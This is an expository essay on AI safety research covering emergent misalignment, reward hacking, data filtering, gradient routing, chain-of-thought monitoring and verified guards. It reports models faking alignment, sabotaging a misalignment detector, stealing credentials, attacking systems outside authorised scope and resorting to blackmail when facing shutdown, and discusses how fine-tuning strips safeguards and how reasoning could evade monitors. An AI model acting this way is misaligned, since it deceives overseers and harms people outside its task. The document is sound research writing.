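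Such a shift could happen quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model starts out treating a helpful assistant as 999 times more likely than a malicious one to have written its answers. The helpful assistant hides a flaw in 1 per cent of its programs and the malicious one in 50 per cent, so each flawed example multiplies the odds of the malicious assistant by 50. After one example the helpful assistant is still about 20 times more likely, but after two the malicious one is 2.5 times more likely. If a teacher has asked for flawed code, both assistants would supply it, so the odds hardly move. Gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation, but the account explains why the reason for the flaws matters.

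Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) support part of it in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent by strengthening single features in four open models, and they traced the features to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same material reliably made a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on the pages themselves did not.

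Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) also found that the form of the data matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content, which cut misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. They also found that a fine-tuned model behaves worse on prompts that the original model represents as similar to the training data. The correlation between a prompt's distance from that data and the malice of the response averaged −0.73. Models instructed to act evil showed no such pattern, so the researchers reject the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to an evil character. Their evidence counts against a complete switch, but less against a character that appears mainly on prompts similar to the training data.

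*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. The researchers agree that emergent misalignment exists but disagree about what it is.

### Good behaviour in the wrong tests

Wang and colleagues found that 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples in each, almost eliminated the misaligned answers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw an equally fast recovery, but noticed that their safe examples were much longer than the harmful ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They used a different model and financial advice instead of code, so their result doesn't refute the earlier one, but it is a reason to check it.

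A recovery may also be incomplete in a way that standard tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code. But when told to format its answers as Python strings, as in the training data, a model trained on a mixture with only 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22 per cent of the time. Models trained on 10,000 good examples after the bad ones could also still misbehave when a prompt resembled code.

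In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes containing poison. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A tester who didn't know about the fish recipes would have had little reason to ask about fishing trips. They also weakened one of the original comparisons by showing that a newer model, GPT-4.1, became misaligned even when it trained on insecure code requested for teaching, provided the test questions mentioned an educational purpose.

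### What a model learns from cheating

Few developers would deliberately train a model to write insecure code, but many reward cheating by accident, because a model can often score well without doing the task. This is called reward hacking. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* (2025) describes a study of it that Anthropic published in November 2025. The researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

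Further training on human preferences made the model behave well in conversation but not in programming. It worked better to say in the prompt, during the original training, that cheating was allowed. The model still cheated but was far less likely to misbehave in other ways. When the prompt strictly forbade cheating, the misbehaviour got worse. The example of insecure code requested for teaching suggests that cheating with permission doesn't mark a model as dishonest, whereas a model rewarded for cheating against orders learns to disobey.

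Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) independently reproduced the harm and the remedy with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so it could pass only by cheating. By the end, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time and scored worse on tests of misalignment, such as whether a model would frame a colleague. Models that had permission to cheat scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

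The remedy has had mixed results elsewhere. Jose and Stastny report that another team found no measurable benefit from it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which applied the same idea to insecure code, found that a model trained this way could still become malicious if told "You are evil", so the training had not removed the bad behaviour.

Before the programming tasks, Jose and Stastny also trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as useful and compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended it in debate, but these stated opinions did not predict how later training would change it. After it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

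### Cheating on a larger scale

Anthropic has since run a larger experiment. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained one of the company's larger models on 80 real training environments where they knew cheating was possible. An environment is a task together with the software that scores it. They called the trained model Hacker-Opus.

One of their simulations copied an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, during a security test. In this simulation, Hacker-Opus stole credentials, tried to fetch the answer key from Hugging Face and tried to take over the grader. In another, the researchers told it that only targets inside the test were permitted, but it described an outside company's systems as real and then attacked them. The version from before the cheating never made an unauthorised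 attack, which is fairly strong evidence that the additional training caused the attacks, although it doesn't prove that reward hacking caused the July incident.

Hacker-Opus behaved well when there was no sign of a grader. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or earn rewards beyond the current task. The blog post *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) contrasts this with the insecure-code models, whose bad behaviour spread to almost everything. It suggests that the damage from automatically graded tasks may mostly stay within such tasks. But Hacker-Opus gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader, so anyone who can make a request look like a graded task may get the bad behaviour.

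Developers also don't always choose rewards with full care. ITmedia (2026) reports, in a Japanese article on Anthropic's safety measures, that the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026 while it reviewed them. More than 10 per cent of the environments had problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings. Two months earlier, Anthropic had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking.

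### Is AI easy to control?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope drew a more hopeful conclusion from how training works. Their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), a more pessimistic critic's reply. AI developers can read and change every weight in a model, whereas an animal breeder can choose which animals reproduce but cannot adjust every connection in a dog's brain. Developers also control what the model sees and what earns a reward, and they can rerun an experiment as often as they can afford.

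Belrose and Pope argued that if a network were secretly planning to kill its developers, gradient descent would weaken the circuitry that produced the plan. A person, by contrast, can hide a wish for years without acting on it, and nothing in the brain necessarily removes it. On their view, a model has little room for goals of its own and mostly learns what its developers teach it.

Their argument fits much of the evidence. A few randomly placed coins largely fixed the CoinRun agent, a small amount of good data improved OpenAI's misaligned models, and a sentence permitting cheating changed what models learned from it. Emergent misalignment is also partly encouraging. If a few thousand bad examples can make a model generally bad, a modest number of good ones might make it generally good, because pretraining has already taught it what people mean by good behaviour. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*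 reports that even Yudkowsky was among those who saw the result as very good news for this reason.

But gradient descent corrects only what affects the score. In the two-input network, once the weights add up to 3, the error and the slope for each weight are zero, regardless of how the network would respond to other inputs. The CoinRun developers had access to every weight and controlled every reward, yet training left the agent running to the right because doing so never lowered its score. Gradient descent would likewise leave a secret plan in place if the plan made no difference to the model's outputs in training. Some training methods steadily shrink all weights, which could erode such a plan, but they would not reliably remove one that shared its weights with useful skills.

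Someone with access to the weights might find the plan anyway. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* replies that having the weights is very different from understanding them, and that interpretability research is slow. The partial results from Claude 3.5 Haiku support this. Access to the weights is still valuable, since Wang and colleagues needed it to find the toxic persona feature. They saw the feature become more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, before the model gave any misaligned answers in their tests. But they already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for.

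Developers also cannot always easily tell what they have taught a model. In a 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 read company emails saying that it would be shut down, and it resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of relevant scenarios. Palat (2026), in *Did internet's 'evil AI' stories shape Claude’s blackmail behaviour?*, reports that Anthropic first suspected its later training but now blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on surviving. The model had learned this behaviour from its data, as Belrose and Pope would expect, but nobody had meant to teach it. Anthropic says it has removed the behaviour from newer models, and that explaining why such conduct is wrong worked better than demonstrating good conduct.

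Belrose and Pope are right that developers have far more control than breeders. The experiments suggest that developers can usually change a behaviour once they have found it and can reproduce it in training, but Belrose and Pope's critics better explain why a developer may not find it. We can't tell from these experiments whether the 1 per cent estimate is right, because the models mostly misbehaved in ways researchers could see and measure.

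### Is "goal" the right word?

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but few people would say it wants to. Langosco and colleagues tried to make the distinction between pursuing a goal and following fixed rules precise by comparing the two as explanations of an agent's path. In a small grid, their method gave a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed to a policy that reliably reached the wrong place, and about 7 per cent to one that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. Having a goal in this sense requires no awareness or desire. The CoinRun agent qualifies because it reaches the end of levels it has never seen, by routes it could not have memorised.

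The word "goal" suits the insecure-code models less well. A model that recommends a bank robbery in one answer and praises a dictator in the next isn't obviously working towards anything. Its behaviour may also change if the user mentions fish. "Character" or "habit" describes this better. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports a similar distinction, drawn by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, between reflexes, such as a clickbait writing style that persists whatever the user asks for, and goal-seeking, in which a model plans many steps towards a result. He suspects, from his own experience using the models, that reflexes carry over from training to ordinary use and that goal-seeking mostly doesn't.

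Hacker-Opus did seek a goal in his sense. It adapted its methods to each situation and kept going through long sequences of actions, and its written reasoning showed a strong desire for a high score. The goal apparently lasted only as long as the task. A model like that can still break into a real company's computers during the task, but it has no evident reason to hide for months or to prevent its developers from retraining it, two of the things people fear most from an AI with lasting goals.

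## Which safety features can still be built in before or during training?

Most of the rules that nanotechnologists wrote for replicators have some counterpart for large language models. The table lists the closest counterpart to each rule, with its results on the four tests for an architecture-level safety lever.

| Replicator rule | Nearest AI counterpart | Fixed in advance? | Known mechanism? | Checkable by inspection? | Stays in place in use? |
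|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need an artificial "vitamin" | A model too big to run without scarce chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, because chips spread and models shrink |
| Take instructions by broadcast | A model served remotely from the developer's computers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until someone steals or publishes the weights |
| Route control signals through the whole device | Weights divided among many chips, so that no chip's share works alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until someone copies every share |
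| Stop at a termination date | An expiry check in the software that runs the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, because anyone with the weights can delete it |
| Never evolve | Weights frozen after training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until someone else can retrain them |
| Encrypt the blueprint so that any error ruins it | None | – | – | – | – |
| Use a factory instead of free-standing replicators | Narrow tools instead of one general model | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, at a cost in usefulness |

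Needing scarce chips limits a model less reliably than needing a supplied vitamin limits a replicator, because chips become less scarce. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory for the weights alone. That takes 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, or 4 newer chips with 288 gigabytes each. If engineers compress each weight to half a byte, two of the newer chips are enough.

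Remote serving is a better barrier because users never receive the weights, so they can't retrain the model or strip out its safeguards. But unlike a broadcast-controlled replicator, which has no blueprint, a served model has all its weights with it on the developer's computers. Remote serving does nothing to restrain the model itself once the developer connects it to the internet, as OpenAI's own agents demonstrated when they attacked Hugging Face.

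Encrypting a replicator's blueprint has no real counterpart in neural networks. Gradient descent works only if a small change in the weights makes a small change in behaviour, and encryption destroys that property. A developer can encrypt the stored weights against thieves, but a computer ordinarily has to decrypt them to run the model, and anyone who obtains the decrypted weights can then adjust them a little at a time.

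The counterparts in the first five rows control where a model runs and who can alter it, but they don't affect what it has learned. Developers have to intervene in training to keep an ability out of the weights, and they have made the most progress with knowledge that comes from a small share of the data.

### Leaving facts out of the training text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to produce models that know little about biological weapons. They used a language model to compile a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on related subjects, and a simple program flagged every training document containing at least two of the terms. Their strict filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the main training set. A milder version sent flagged documents from the last stage of pretraining to a classifier, a small network that sorts text into categories,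 and restored the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the filters. They tested them on multiple-choice questions about virology and laboratory methods, as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original test, where guessing among four options should score 25. So they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a second format in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and their general abilities showed no decline.

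The study's most important comparison is between filtering the training data and removing knowledge after training. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. On the basic tests, this worked about as well as filtering. But even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models gained no knowledge of the dangerous subject from it. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas earlier methods had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

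These results make sense if circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the weights, whereas filtering keeps most of it out. The attack was small compared with pretraining. It used 305 million tokens, about 0.06 per cent of the 550 billion that the models originally learned from, and took 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power, because the documents and questions they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

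Filtering also shares a weakness with the vitamin rule, because it works only if nobody supplies the missing facts. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A model with a search engine could find such papers itself. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them worse at using the abstracts, but none of the defences held when a model was both fine-tuned and given the facts.

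### How durable is ignorance?

A filter that classifies whole documents will miss dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless ones. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up some French from phrases quoted in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. They used medicine as the unwanted subject and tried to preserve biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about a thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models.

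Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than the unfiltered one did. This is evidence against the worry that filtering may leave a model too ignorant of a subject to recognise which requests to refuse.

A large handicap in pretraining does not guarantee much resistance to retraining, however. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also removed medical text, then fine-tuned their models on medical research articles until they predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model. They compared four defences, the last of which was their own:

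| Defence, in a model with about 1 billion weights | Fine-tuning tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 100,000 |
| Filtering documents, then removing knowledge after training | 150,000 |
| Filtering tokens | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents and suppressing medicine during pretraining | 2,090,000 |

Suppression means running gradient descent in reverse. After every 50 ordinary training steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical text they had filtered out. This hardly affected the model's predictions of general text, though it did some damage in biology. Suppression's advantage over filtering alone grew from threefold in their smallest model to twentyfold in their largest. Still, two million tokens is only about twenty books.

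Glarou and Jaggi found that 100,000 tokens of further training could undo a filter, while O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 305 million, but the two groups measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. Glarou and Jaggi's models had learned from educational web pages, so part of their rapid improvement probably came from learning how research articles are written rather than from gaining medical knowledge.

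In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) avoided the mismatch by using only Wikipedia. They trained a model with 254 million weights on everything but the biology articles, then needed 85 million tokens of biology to bring it up to the level of an unfiltered model. The filter had removed about 137 million tokens, so an attacker would have to put back well over half of the missing text. If that holds for larger models, filtering comes reasonably close to inherent safety against an attacker who doesn't already have the data.

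Filters miss some hazardous documents and remove some harmless ones. Shilov and colleagues note that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier caught 98 per cent of hazardous biology documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it selected were hazardous. At those rates, filtering a training set with 100,000 hazardous documents would leave 2,000 of them in place and remove about 125,000 harmless ones. An inspector could check the filter and sample the remaining data, but could not read all of it.

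### Facts are easier to filter than habits

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering training data seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs precise information, found in only a few documents, to answer a question about a virus, while rudeness or a readiness to go along with harmful requests requires no special information. Other researchers have found that removing toxic text can make a model easier to provoke into toxic replies, perhaps because it has learned less about what to avoid.

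Filtering training data is a partial safeguard against biological weapons and a weak one against hacking. A developer could remove descriptions of past attacks but would have to keep ordinary code, since few customers want a model that can't program.

Developers already filter pretraining data for some purposes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information from one language model's data, and leaves more tailored detection of individual harms to future work. This filtering is much less targeted than in the biology experiments.

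### Giving a skill its own compartment

Another way to imitate the missing phosgene tank is to let the model learn a dangerous subject, but only in a part of the network that the developer can delete. The method, gradient routing, needs only a small change to training. A network with two weights, a core weight c and a module weight m, shows how it works:

y = (c + m)x.

Suppose c starts at 1 and m at 0, and the single hazardous training example pairs an input of 2 with a right answer of 6. The weights must add up to 3 to produce that answer. Ordinary gradient descent changes both equally and ends with c = 2 and m = 1. If the developer then deletes m, the network outputs 4, halfway between its original answer of 2 and the hazardous answer of 6, so the core has kept half of what the network learned. With gradient routing, the developer blocks changes to c whenever the example is hazardous,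 so training ends with c = 1 and m = 2. The full network still outputs 6, but deleting m returns the output to its original 2.

Gradient routing's main advantage over filtering is that it copes better with hazardous text that developers fail to label correctly, and they can't label all of it correctly. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) confined what a model learned from the word "California" to a single position in its internal activity. They found that Oregon, Texas and Sacramento ended up there too, although they had routed none of those words. They attribute this to what they call absorption. Once a module becomes useful for a subject, it also helps predict unlabelled text about that subject. This reduces the error on that text, which leaves less training pressure on the rest of the model to learn the same material.

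Shilov and colleagues measured absorption with children's stories in English and Spanish. They treated Spanish as the dangerous subject and deliberately left a fifth of it, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. A filter would have let all of these tokens through to ordinary training. After they deleted the Spanish compartment, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. By this measure, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network, and larger models leaked less.

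Compartments can make the rest of the model worse. Cloud and colleagues confined virology to a compartment in a model with 700 million weights by routing just 20 words, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the compartment badly damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text, and they had to repair it with further training. Even then, the final loss was still 0.18 higher on hazardous biology and 0.03 higher on general text. Shilov and colleagues used a gentler method, selective gradient masking, which switches off the compartment during training on text known to be safe, so that the core learns to work without it. In their Wikipedia experiment, the penalty was equivalent to losing 5 or 6 per cent of the computing power. The resulting model was about as hard to retrain as a strictly filtered one, and restoring its knowledge of biology took seven times as much biology data as for a model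 treated after training.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) made the compartments optional by giving one model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A hospital could then receive the version with virology while the public received only the core. Producing five such versions by filtering the training data would require five training runs, but the modular method needed only one. The models ranged from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the performance gap between retained and removed subjects widened with size.

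When Roland and colleagues left half the data unlabelled, their method again beat filtering. With the relevant modules switched off, the model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 60 per cent of the way through training, compared with 85 per cent for a filtered model. Much of the remaining performance is probably general skill with language, but the method still left the model with some knowledge of those subjects.

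It is doubtful that this would work for hacking. The security texts in the experiment were research papers, while the core learned from a large collection of computer code, so switching off the security module would leave the programming ability in place. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that if dangerous and useful skills overlap enough, there may be no way to separate them cleanly. They also don't know whether later fine-tuning would preserve the separation.

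Compartments may help control what a network does as well as what it knows. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to choose diamonds over ghosts on a small grid where each round could end at either. The reward could distinguish the two only in checked rounds, and the agent could see which squares were under observation. Ordinary training produced an agent that avoided ghosts under observation and went to nearby ones otherwise. They then routed what the agent learned in checked rounds into separate diamond and ghost modules, and used only the diamond module. With 5 per cent of squares under observation, this matched the other methods with six times as much checking. This is a toy problem, but the method addresses the difficulty that the CoinRun agent posed, because it changes what the network learns without needing a better reward.

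A compartment does fairly well on the four tests. The developer chooses it in advance, the mechanism is clear, and an inspector can confirm that the module is gone. But the inspector can't tell by looking at the core whether the core also learned the subject, so the developer has to test the model and try retraining it.

### Fewer connections to trace

Networks would be easier to inspect if their units had fewer connections. In an ordinary network, each unit may receive signals from thousands of others. To reduce these connections, researchers at OpenAI trained language models in which nearly all the weights are exactly zero. They started with a normal network and forced more and more weights to zero during training.

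Having fewer connections makes a network easier to inspect. If each unit has 1,000 inputs, a signal traced back through three layers could have taken any of a billion paths. If only 1 per cent of the connections remain, each unit has 10 inputs and there are a thousand possible paths. A unit with few connections is also less able to take part in many unrelated tasks at once.

The researchers looked for circuits, the smallest sets of connected units that can do a given task. One task was to close quoted text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with similar overall performance. Deleting only a task's circuit severely damaged the model's performance on that task, which is good evidence that the researchers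 had found the parts that mattered. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained one at a time.

Sparse training needs substantially more computing power, however, and models are hard to keep readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. The models in the biology filtering experiment had 6.9 billion weights, and even those were not competitive products. OpenAI's researchers have also trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with mathematical "bridges" that translate between the two. This might let people use a readable model to study a capable one.

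Sparsity could make other safety features inspectable, which would be valuable because trained networks fail inspection more often than any other test. It doesn't block any hazard on its own, and for now it works at a scale where models have few dangerous abilities to find.

### Reasoning in plain text

Language models often write out intermediate steps before answering a hard question, so people can already read some of their reasoning, though developers didn't plan it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes argued that models write out these steps partly because their architecture requires it.

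Most language models are transformers, in which each token passes through a fixed stack of layers and signals only move up. Suppose a model has 60 layers, each layer can do one step of a calculation, and the problem takes 600 steps, each of which depends on the one before. The model can't finish the calculation before it writes its next token, but it can write down intermediate results, which then enter at the bottom of the stack as input for later tokens. The written reasoning therefore serves as a working memory that people can read.

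Reading a model's written reasoning can expose bad intentions before the model acts on them. Hacker-Opus, for example, wrote openly about wanting a high score. But the architecture requires writing only when a task needs more consecutive steps than the layers can handle, so a model could make a short, simple decision to deceive someone without writing anything down. Even on long tasks, the architecture doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean, and a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code.

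Korbak and colleagues therefore called the opportunity fragile. If developers penalise bad thoughts in the written reasoning, the model may learn to leave them out of the text without changing what it does. If developers reward only the final answer, the reasoning may drift into shorthand that works for the model but that people can't follow. Developers could also adopt architectures that feed a layer's internal numbers directly back into the model's first layer. These might be more efficient, since a token carries much less information than the numbers behind it, but the model would no longer need to reason in readable text.

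A developer can settle only one part of this in advance, by leaving out any such private return path, and an inspector can check the network's diagram to confirm that the path is absent. Without it, long calculations have to pass through text. Whether people can understand that text depends on training, and someone still has to read it and act on it, so the monitoring itself is add-on safety.

### A learned part in a checked machine

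A more familiar option for safety engineers is to accept that the learned part will make mistakes and design the rest of the system so that they do little harm. In a car, a neural network might set the speed while a much simpler program measures the distance to the next obstacle and brakes if the car gets too close. Control engineers call this a Simplex architecture. They verify the backup thoroughly and don't need to verify the network.

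Take a car moving at 20 metres per second. The backup needs 0.2 seconds to react, in which the car covers 4 metres, and the brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

4 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 44 metres.

If the backup takes over before an obstacle is closer than that, the car won't hit anything stationary, whatever speed the network outputs. The backup passes all four tests. It is an active guard in chemical engineering terms, but it makes the car's safety independent of millions of weights that nobody understands.

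It still needs the obstacle's location, and cars often rely on another neural network for that. The National Academies make the same point about operating conditions. Engineers can design a driving system only for motorways in daylight and good weather, and prevent it from operating outside those conditions. Satellite positioning can show whether the car is on a motorway. If a learned vision system has to recognise fog, some of its mistakes will leave the car driving in conditions it was never designed for.

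The system also can't reliably detect when something is unfamiliar. Networks tend to learn only the features that their training task requires. One classifier, for example, distinguished bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background. Such a network may treat a new kind of vehicle as normal if it differs from known vehicles in a way that training didn't require the network to learn. The National Academies recommend designing for this uncertainty. If the car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down as it approaches so that it can observe the object better. At 10 metres per second, the stopping distance in the example falls to 12 metres.

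Engineers can't prove that the network itself is safe, because they can't specify in terms of pixels what it means for an image to contain a car. They can sometimes prove that altering the pixels by less than a certain amount won't change the network's answer. According to the National Academies, those methods cover only narrow kinds of alteration and don't scale to large networks, so engineers must rely on testing.

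### Proofs about a model of the world

Some researchers hope to extend the verified backup to much more general AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the outside world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI's actions meet the specification according to the world model. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof is about its actions.

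The braking car has all three parts. Its world model is the formula for stopping distance, its specification is that the car must not hit anything, and its verifier checks a few lines of algebra. The example also shows the main objection to the plan, which is that the world model can be wrong. If the road is icy and the brakes slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second, the car needs 204 metres to stop. It crashes even though the proof that 44 metres is enough contains no error.

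A proof that a car is safe needs a model of the road, and engineers can handle this by assuming the worst surface they expect. Modeling the world gets harder as the AI can affect more things. A proof that a general-purpose assistant won't help anyone make a virus more dangerous would need a model of how viruses behave in the body, and probably of what readers would do with its answers. People would also have to define harm precisely. Yudkowsky faced much the same problem in defining Friendliness, except that his definition was part of the AI's goals and this one would be in a separate document.

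Supporters can reply that the world model need not be perfect. It can give probabilities and use cautious assumptions, and experts can debate an explicit model more productively than a set of weights. The approach looks promising for tasks with a narrow interface to the world, such as controlling a power station or writing software to an exact specification. It seems unlikely to be usable soon for open-ended conversation, where the model would have to cover most of the world to determine whether an answer is safe.

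### A predictor with no goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed building AI without goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues described a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions, with a realistic estimate of how uncertain the answers are. Besides helping with research, it could estimate the chance that another AI system's proposed action will cause harm and block the action if the chance is too high.

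The system would consider many theories at once. Suppose it gives one theory a 90 per cent chance of being right, a second 9 per cent and a third 1 per cent. The theories put the chance that an action causes harm at 0.1, 1 and 90 per cent respectively. The overall risk is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 1.1 per cent.

A system that used only its most probable theory would have estimated the risk at 0.1 per cent. Almost all the danger comes from a theory to which the system assigns a low probability, so a guard with a 1 per cent limit would block the action only if the estimate included that theory.

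This is the closest AI proposal to Phoenix and Drexler's nanofactory. If people want knowledge from AI, perhaps they can get it without building something that pursues its own goals.

But the predictor would itself be a trained system. Its developers could leave out motors, internet access and memory between questions, and an inspector could check that they had. The inspector could not confirm from the weights that the predictor wouldn't distort its answers in situations the training data never covered. Averaging over the guard's theories also doesn't help if none of them describes the real danger.

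It may also be easy to restore the agency that a Scientist AI leaves out. A user can ask which action is most likely to achieve some result, carry it out, report what happened and ask again. A short program could automate this, and the program and predictor together would be an agent even though the predictor had not changed. Keeping a Scientist AI non-agentic therefore depends on controlling who can connect it to what, much as the broadcast architecture depended on controlling who could transmit.

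## What does it cost to make an AI system less general?

Phoenix and Drexler expected their nanofactory to be both safer and more efficient than free-standing replicators, so a manufacturer would have lost nothing by choosing it. Restricting an AI system, however, usually makes it less useful. A model without the knowledge needed to write exploits may also be worse at fixing software, and an assistant that needs approval before every action takes longer to finish a job.

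The safety tax is the share of performance that a developer gives up for safety at equal cost:

safety tax = 1 − (restricted system's performance ÷ unrestricted system's performance).

Suppose $1,000 a day pays for either an unrestricted system that resolves 50 customer complaints or a restricted one that resolves 40. The tax, meaning the share of output lost to the restriction, is 1 − 40/50, or 20 per cent. It varies with the work. A model without knowledge of virology would resolve just as many complaints, but it might be useless to a vaccine laboratory.

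Generality is the range of tasks a system can perform, and autonomy is how much it does without a person's approval. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous but narrow, while a chatbot with no access to other software is general but has almost no autonomy. Much of the debate about restricting AI has been about autonomy, but the two are hard to separate in practice because people most want to leave a system running by itself when it can do many things.

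### Two developers and a penalty

Even a modest cost of restricting a system can determine what competing companies build. In this invented example, two developers each choose between a restricted system and a general one. The first number in each cell is developer A's earnings, and the second is developer B's.

| | B restricts | B builds a general system |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
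| A builds a general system | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

Going general earns A 10 instead of 8 if B restricts its system, and 5 instead of 3 if B goes general too. B faces the same choice, so both go general and earn 5 each, although they would each have earned 8 if both had restricted their systems. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky's 2001 warning about projects that cheat rested on similar reasoning.

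Suppose a government imposes a penalty of 4 on anyone who builds a general system. Going general then earns 6 against a restricted rival and 1 against a general one, while restricting still earns 8 and 3, so both developers restrict. Any expected penalty above 2 would be enough. If the government catches only half of the violators, the expected penalty falls from 4 to 2, and the developers no longer have a reason to prefer restriction.

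A promise to restrict AI systems can sometimes hold without a penalty if the developers face the same choice every year and each can see what the other has built. A developer that breaks the promise gains 2 in the first year, but if its rival then stops restricting too, the developer earns 5 instead of 8 in every later year. This fails if cheating is hard to see, or if a developer thinks one good year will put it permanently ahead.

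All of this assumes that the general system earns more. If a restricted system performed just as well, as the nanofactory was supposed to, nobody would gain by switching to a general one and no penalty would be necessary. People have disagreed since at least 2012 about how closely restricted AI systems can match general ones.

### Karnofsky's tools

In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised Yudkowsky's organisation for planning to build an agent when a tool would do. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. The agent then carries out the action, whereas the tool only displays it, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives.

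Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. The program has no goal that tricking the driver into taking that route would advance. Karnofsky thought that almost all software worked this way or easily could, and he expected the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. As long as choosing an action and executing it are separate steps in the program, the programmer can leave out the execution step.

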